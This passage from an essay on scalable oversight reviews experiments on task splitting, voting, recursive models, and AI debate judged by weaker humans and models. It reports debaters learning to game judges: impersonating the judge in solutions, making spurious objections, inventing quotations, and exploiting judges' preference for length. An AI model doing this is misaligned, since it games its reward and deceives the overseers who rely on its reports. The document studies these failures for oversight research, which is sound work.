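Splitting can lose information even when every part is accurate. For example, a growing resentment may show only in details too minor for a chapter summary. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn better ways to split a book, but they doubt this would solve every such problem. More training higher up the tree didn't help, since a model trained only on the first group of passages and their joint summary did about as well as one trained on the whole tree.

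### How errors add up

The arithmetic for a hundred rounds of amplification also applies to a hundred steps of reasoning. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The chance is already down to one half after 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it takes 693 steps to fall that far, so a small improvement in each step allows a much longer task.

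The 37% figure assumes that errors are independent. If the model instead misunderstands 1% of questions completely and makes no mistakes on the rest, all 100 steps are right 99% of the time. The calculation also assumes that a single wrong step makes the conclusion fail. If errors are independent but the conclusion can tolerate any ten wrong steps, like the stable arguments in debate, its chance of failing is below one in ten million.

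In practice, a model's accuracy may also change as it works. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to have made no mistakes by the fifteenth. Models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in their context. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

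*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) likewise gave models an explicit procedure for each task and found that their accuracy fell as if small random errors were accumulating, with no sudden collapse in reasoning. One remedy, which *LEAD* (2026) calls atomic decomposition, is to show the model only the current state of the problem at each step. This removes the distraction of old mistakes but also prevents the model from detecting that an earlier step was wrong.

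#### What voting can fix

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined such isolated steps with voting. Their task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. For each move, the system samples answers until one is ahead of every other by k votes. If each sample is right with probability p, and all wrong samples agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

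$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

For p = 99%, voting changes the chance of a faultless result as follows:

| Samples for each step | 100 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | Practically zero |
| Majority of three | 97% | Practically zero |
| First answer to lead by three | 99.99% | 34% |
| First answer to lead by four | Over 99.99% | 99% |

A lead of four takes only about four samples per step on average, because the samples nearly always agree. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models that don't reason at length before answering. They also discarded badly formatted answers, since a formatting mistake may be a sign that the rest is wrong too.

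Voting fails if the copies make the same mistake. Suppose a copy gets each of 99 steps right 99.6% of the time, but gets the remaining step right only 40% of the time because most copies misread it in the same way. The average accuracy is still 99%. With one attempt per step, all 100 steps are right about 27% of the time. Requiring a lead of four votes reduces this to 16%, and a larger lead reduces it further, because voting now favours the wrong answer on the difficult step.

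Meyerson and colleagues state that this can't happen if, at every step, no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Researchers can check this condition for Towers of Hanoi because they know every right move, but an overseer who doesn't know the answers can't check it. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes.

### Language models that call themselves

In the Hanoi experiment, people decided in advance what counted as a step. *Recursive Language Models* describes a system in which the model writes code to divide a long text and chooses what to ask copies of itself. At depth 0, the model can search the text with code but can't call copies. At depth 1, it can call ordinary copies, and at greater depths those copies can call others.

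Two of the tests use lists of questions that the model has to sort by type. In OOLONG, the answer depends on nearly every entry in the list. In OOLONG-Pairs, it depends on nearly every pair of entries. The scores, out of 100, were:

| Method | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
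| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Much of the gain on pairs came at depth 0, where the model could search the text with code from outside its context but couldn't split anything among copies. Calling copies helped GPT-5 further, and more depth helped most on pairs. Qwen3-Coder got worse on OOLONG beyond depth 1 because it often made syntax errors, and at greater depths its copies made them too. The test sets have only 50 OOLONG tasks and 20 pairs tasks, so a difference of two points means little.

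On OOLONG, a direct answer from GPT-5 cost 14 cents on average, while depth 1 cost 43 cents and depth 2 cost $1.10. These averages include a few runs in which the model had difficulty and kept making calls. Claude Code, another widely used system, scored 48.0 on OOLONG for 98 cents and 6.5 on pairs for $2.99 with the text stored in a file, although it used a different model.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of this work with two other models and 20 questions per condition. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 by answering directly, 60.0 at depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0, 42.1 and 33.7 in the same conditions. But Wang's notes attribute a zero for direct answers to formatting, since the model found the answers but wrote them in the wrong form, so we can infer little about reasoning from the rise at depth 1.

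On a simpler task, finding one number in a long text, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 100% to 85% and then 70%, while the time per question rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. In one run at depth 2, the model was asked for "magic numbers" mentioned in the text and instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Wang ran each condition only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, Yang and colleagues' theorem about what deep recursion can compute assumes that calls return correct answers, and these models' calls often didn't.

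How a task is split may matter more than how deep the tree goes. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of a set of long reasoning problems directly and 50.6% with recursion, but on the mathematics problems recursion cut its score from 26.0% to 5.6%. When researchers added hints on how to split the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. The best result thus depended on people who already understood the structure of the problems, and an overseer may not have that understanding.

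### Training without a stronger teacher

None of these recursive systems has to learn from its own amplified answers, as X did in 2018. Some training methods from 2026 come closer to doing this. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one model to split a question into subquestions. A second model solves the question using the subquestions as hints, then learns to produce the solution without the hints. This resembles amplification followed by distillation, except that the training data include the right answers.

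*SAGE-32B* (2026) calls its method "Distillation and Amplification", but its model learns from a larger one that has already carried out the tasks. *Recursive Language Models* similarly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on only 1,000 transcripts from Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion, and improved the smaller model's performance by a median of 28%. Amplification, by contrast, is meant for cases where developers have neither an answer key nor a stronger model they trust.

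An experiment on that case could let a weak model use any number of copies of itself, and test whether the group can acquire a stronger model's knowledge. Experts would score the results, as in sandwiching. The group would probably do well at sorting a long list, because even a weak model can judge each entry. It would do badly at translating an idiom that the weak model had never learned. In real amplification, the gap in each round is smaller, since the assistant is only slightly weaker than the model it helps to train. The experiment would therefore need many rounds to test whether small losses of knowledge build up as mistakes did in the book summaries.

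## Experiments on debate with human and model judges

In most experiments on splitting tasks, the copies of a model had no incentive to mislead anyone. In a debate, one side often has to defend a wrong answer, so experimenters can test whether a judge learns the truth from models arguing to win. They choose questions with known answers, hide the answers from the judge, and count how often the judge is right.

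### Debate, consultancy and no help at all

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a typical debate experiment. The debaters can read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judge hasn't read it and has to choose between two answers to a question about it, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. The debaters can show the judge certified quotes from the story, so they can't simply invent evidence.

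Some experimenters also ask judges to answer without help, to find out how much they already know. Another common comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where nobody argues against the model. The adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser also scores 50%.

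Comparing debate with an adviser who is assigned an answer can make debate look better than it is. Suppose an adviser free to choose would pick the right answer 80% of the time. A judge who trusted this adviser would also be right 80% of the time, but only 50% if the experimenters assigned the adviser's answers at random. If judges are right 70% of the time after debates, debate does 20 points better than the assigned adviser but 10 points worse than the free one.

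Some researchers therefore use open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses what to argue. This measures more fairly what an honest adviser can contribute, while assigned consultancy is closer to the case of a model that deliberately misleads the judge.

### Missing facts and missing ability

In the first experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate questions from QuALITY, a reading test with long texts, in one or two turns. Neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

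Michael and colleagues (2023) tested debate with judges who could not see the text. Debate did better than consultancy when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues note that many judges in the human consultancies went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence.

With stronger language models, debate began to work without human debaters. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped weaker judges answer questions about hidden texts, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) then tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, where the judge could often see the whole problem. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller there. When the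 debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

These results differ because some judges lacked facts, while others had the facts but couldn't work out what followed from them. If the question is whether a character in a hidden story stole the money, one genuine quote may settle it, because the judge can trust the quote. In a maths problem, the judge already has all the facts, but a false step may look just like a true one to a judge who can't do the algebra, and there is no certificate to tell them apart.

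The judge in the supply contract debate may lack both the time to read 300 pages and the expertise to understand them. A judge who only lacks time can learn a lot from three well-chosen passages, but one who doesn't know contract law might not understand why those passages matter, even after reading every page. The hidden-text experiments mostly provide evidence about judges who lack time, and universality also has to cover judges who lack expertise.

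None of these four groups trained a model to win debates, although Khan and colleagues made existing models more persuasive. All four had answer keys, so they could count the judges' wrong choices, but they would have had more trouble noticing when a judge chose the right answer because of a false argument.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested newer models on problems that the judge could see in full. One copy of a model proposes a solution, and another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and argues for its view. Neither copy has to defend a position it rejects. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the judge sees the same solution and the proposer's defence of it, but there is no critic.

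The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Automated tests or a hidden answer determined whether each solution was correct, so the researchers could tell when a judge had been misled.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 75% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 43%. The table gives the share of problems each model solved alone, and the change in macro-F1 when debate replaced consultancy.

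| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

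The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The range in the first row comes from two versions of the judge's instructions, and Elasky and colleagues treat the lower figure as more reliable.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a judge to benefit. The critic has to be better at recognizing wrong solutions than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. The size of the ability gap doesn't explain which judges benefited, since Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B each solved about nine percentage points more problems than their judges, but only the Qwen judge improved.

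For example, if a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, a good judge traces the program on that input, while a poor one just notes that the critic disagrees. In a review of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after debate. The three judges that benefited checked in at least 88% of cases in both conditions. Their rate of accepting wrong solutions also fell by 7 to 10 points.

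On the three pairs where debate worked, argument after the opening statements added almost nothing. Judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases as judges who saw the whole debate. In the debate theorems, later rounds narrow a large dispute to a claim that the judge can decide. These solutions may have been short enough for one objection to narrow the dispute that far.

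A June update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added a maths setting and described the result in terms of a capability threshold above which a weak judge benefits from debate. Such a threshold would matter for universality, because some overseers would be too weak for debate to help at all. But the study tested too few pairs of models to establish whether the threshold is real or where human judges would fall relative to it.

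Cooperation may work better than debate when the models are honest. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that judges reached more accurate verdicts in 10 of 12 conditions when models worked together to resolve their disagreements than when they debated. The judges, which included GPT-4o-mini, were weaker than the models advising them. The result fits Lechner and colleagues' theoretical case for cooperating debaters, but a developer who knew that both models would try to help the judge would have less need for debate.

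Zhang and colleagues simulated a single adviser under questioning by having one model challenge another's answers to difficult exam questions. For some pairs of models but not others, the answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest. When the researchers told the adviser to defend wrong answers, the questioner rejected most of its defences.

### People who start with the wrong belief

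A judge who already has an opinion may consider only the arguments that support it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and several language models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects. About half the people began with a mistaken general belief about their subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

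Each person chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Under consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement is encouraging, but the debate group started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Some of the gain may have come from unlucky guessers who changed their minds. After the debate, 42% of people still chose the false statement.

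Confidence helped identify the better judgments. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, the 28% who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time. Combining several people's choices also helped. The accuracy of votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussion added nothing to what people had learned from the debate.

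The language models in the same study mostly knew the right answers before the debate began:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma had answered most of the questions correctly before the debates, but afterwards it did no better than chance. When a judge starts at 85% accuracy, hearing a good case for each side can lower its accuracy much more than raise it, so these figures don't contradict the human results. They do show that debate can make a weak judge get questions wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

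Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold mistaken beliefs. Debate then reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. An instruction is a poor substitute for a real belief, since a model may keep giving the wrong answer because it was told to.

In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only copy with the right answer after the debate changed it during discussion in 26% of cases, while the only copy with the wrong answer changed it in 18%. In panels of different models, a lone wrong judge changed its answer more often than a lone right one. This is a reason not to treat several copies of one model as independent judges.

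These debaters had no training in winning debates and didn't know what the judges believed. A trained debater could learn which mistakes people commonly make and design its arguments to exploit them. The human judges lacked expertise in the subjects, but they and the debaters took no common test, so the gap in ability between them is also hard to quantify.

### Training models to win

A developer who uses debate for training needs the judge to stay accurate while the debaters learn to influence it. Early attempts to train debaters didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first success, using debates between copies of the same model. Each question came from QuALITY and had two possible answers, and each debater had to defend the wrong one half the time.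 This setup tests whether debates inform the judge, but not whether training makes a model's own answers more truthful.

#### A full training run with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how debate training affects a model's own answers. One network learns to play both Alice, who writes a solution to a competition maths problem, and Bob, who criticizes it. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

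The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solves about 67% of the test problems by itself and doesn't change during training. The debater, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, starts slightly below that level and soon exceeds it. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her reward went up even though her accuracy went down. By 30% of the way through training, she was inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob into about 90% of her solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the judge began to accept unsupported claims.

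To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient. This is the ordinary correlation between whether an answer is right and whether the judge accepts it. Let p be the share of answers that are right, v the share that the judge accepts, and b the share that are both right and accepted. The coefficient is then

$$\frac{b - pv}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,v(1-v)}}$$

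Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 70 of these and 5 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.73. If the judge later accepts 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones, 79% of the verdicts are still correct, but the coefficient falls to 0.34. The coefficient is therefore a good measure of whether a debater has learned to get wrong answers accepted.

With Bob in the game, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers. Debate therefore achieved about 45% of the gain from training on the right answers. Alice's accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. This matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

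Some of this stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A model that learns more slowly will take longer to learn to fool the judge. But slower learning is unlikely to explain all of the stability, because training against a critic that didn't learn did no better than training without one.

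#### Critics who fool the judge

Bob also has an incentive to mislead the judge, since he earns more whenever the judge rejects Alice's answer. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. But a word limit may also leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error.

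Bob's instructions made little difference. One version told him to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but he still learned to find fault with nearly everything. Training also overrode Alice's instruction to give wrong answers, and her accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than an aim the model has learned.

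In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed, often inventing quotations from Alice's solution. When Alice could reply, her accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge. The extra round helped here, unlike in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. However, Alice's replies relied on capital letters and accusations, so the exchange was not a good example of honest argument.

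Kenton and colleagues also discuss two other recent experiments. In one, on easier maths problems, the solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The other used the best of many sampled arguments as a low-compute substitute for training. Adding a critic helped, but optimizing it added little, which is in tension with their own finding that the critic has to learn along with Alice.

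A second critic could help catch spurious objections. According to Li and colleagues, Shao and colleagues (2025) used this idea in large-scale training for mathematical reasoning, with one model criticizing a proof and another criticizing the criticism. Suppose the first critic rejects a proof, claiming that line 7 divides by zero. The second critic only has to check line 7, which is much easier than judging the whole proof. If line 7 doesn't divide by zero, the objection fails, even if the proof has an error elsewhere.

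This is close to how debate is supposed to work, and it has the same weakness, since somebody has to judge the last criticism. A proof also can't be checked against a short answer key, so if both critics overlook the same invalid step, researchers won't notice unless they check the proof by hand or by computer.

#### A negative test of prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models to play prover-estimator debate. Alice and Bob both started from Llama 3.2 1B. The questions came from QuALITY. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided the final subclaims. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with one update to Alice for every five to Bob.

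Guan and Hou report that the debaters failed to learn truthful or robust reasoning, and instead either exploited weaknesses in Bob's estimates or settled into uninformative play. They conclude that the incentives in the theorem don't reliably lead to strategies that training can find, and that the small scale of the models isn't the only cause of the failure.

The experiment can't support such a broad conclusion. Models of this size may be unable to split a question about a long story into useful subclaims, whatever the reward. In runs without any training, Bob sometimes failed even to state a valid probability. The setup also doesn't ensure the theorem's stability condition. To reflect that condition, Guan and Hou checked each final subclaim several times and took the majority verdict, which makes the individual verdicts more reliable but doesn't make the argument stable.

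The models acting as judges were also far more capable than the debaters, which is the opposite of the intended setting. The result is therefore some evidence that the protocol is hard to learn, as Buhl and colleagues had feared, but little evidence about how it works with weak judges and strong debaters. A fairer test would use models that can already construct stable arguments.

### How oversight changes with the ability gap

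Most debate experiments compare a few pairs of models. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels and colleagues, instead relates success to the size of the gap. They measure ability with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If one player has a rating Δ points above another, the expected score of the stronger player is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

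Elasky and colleagues summarize the results for four games: debate, the party game Mafia, finding backdoors in code, and a wargame. At the same Elo gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate. In all four games, it succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

Engels and colleagues studied nested oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps make each stage safer but require more stages, a trade-off that amplification also faces. If each stage succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five stages of a five-stage process succeed 59% of the time. At 98% per stage, all stages of a ten-stage process succeed 82% of the time.

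These games have definite outcomes, so researchers can measure how often an overseer fails. Applying the curves to real AI research requires assuming that a model's rating in such games predicts how well it could deceive an overseer in that research. A model might be only slightly better than its overseer at most tasks but much better at hiding a flaw.

### What an accurate judge has learned

If universality holds, the judge ends up with all the useful information that the debaters have. The best results come close to this for a single fact, whether a solution is correct. In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's own score for recognizing correct solutions, so the judge seems to have learned nearly everything the critic could tell about correctness. The hidden-text experiments also show that judges can learn from people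 or models who know more. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, a fixed judge stayed useful after the debaters had surpassed it.

On an encouraging reading, the overseer only has to recognize a good objection, not keep up with the model in every skill, and stronger models will supply better objections. An extra round helped the weakened judge, which suggests that longer debates could make up for some of the growing gap between overseer and model.

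But a judge can be about as accurate as a critic without dominating it. Suppose a critic is right on 90% of solutions and a judge on 88%, and they disagree on 10%. The critic must be right in 60% of the disagreements, so the judge is missing some of the critic's information.

Kenton and colleagues found more direct evidence of such a gap when they trained Bob separately with the right answers. He learned to classify Alice's solutions well when they rewarded him for that, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, and the judge may have been too noisy or too hard to persuade. Even so, Bob learned to tell whether a solution was correct much more easily than he learned to convince the judge.

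Dominance also covers questions that nobody debated. Carro and colleagues tested a small part of this by asking some people about a related claim instead of the one in the debate. For instance, after a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, they might ask about an accident in 2000. These people were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as those who answered the debated question, but this wasn't significantly better than guessing.

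On a sceptical reading, all of these experiments test the easiest kind of knowledge. Experimenters need an answer key, so they choose questions that someone can settle by reading a story, running a program or checking a calculation. The answers to such questions usually have supporting arguments that people can follow. A judge could score 100% on all of these benchmarks and still learn nothing from a model whose knowledge, like the alien matrix's forecasts, comes without such an argument.

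The answer key also lets the experimenters catch failures that a developer without one could miss. When Alice learned to impersonate the judge, her rising reward looked like progress, and the experimenters could tell she was getting worse only because they had the right answers. A developer asking whether a new training method is safe would see the same rising reward and have nothing to compare it with. For Kenton and colleagues, the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate carry over to such tasks.
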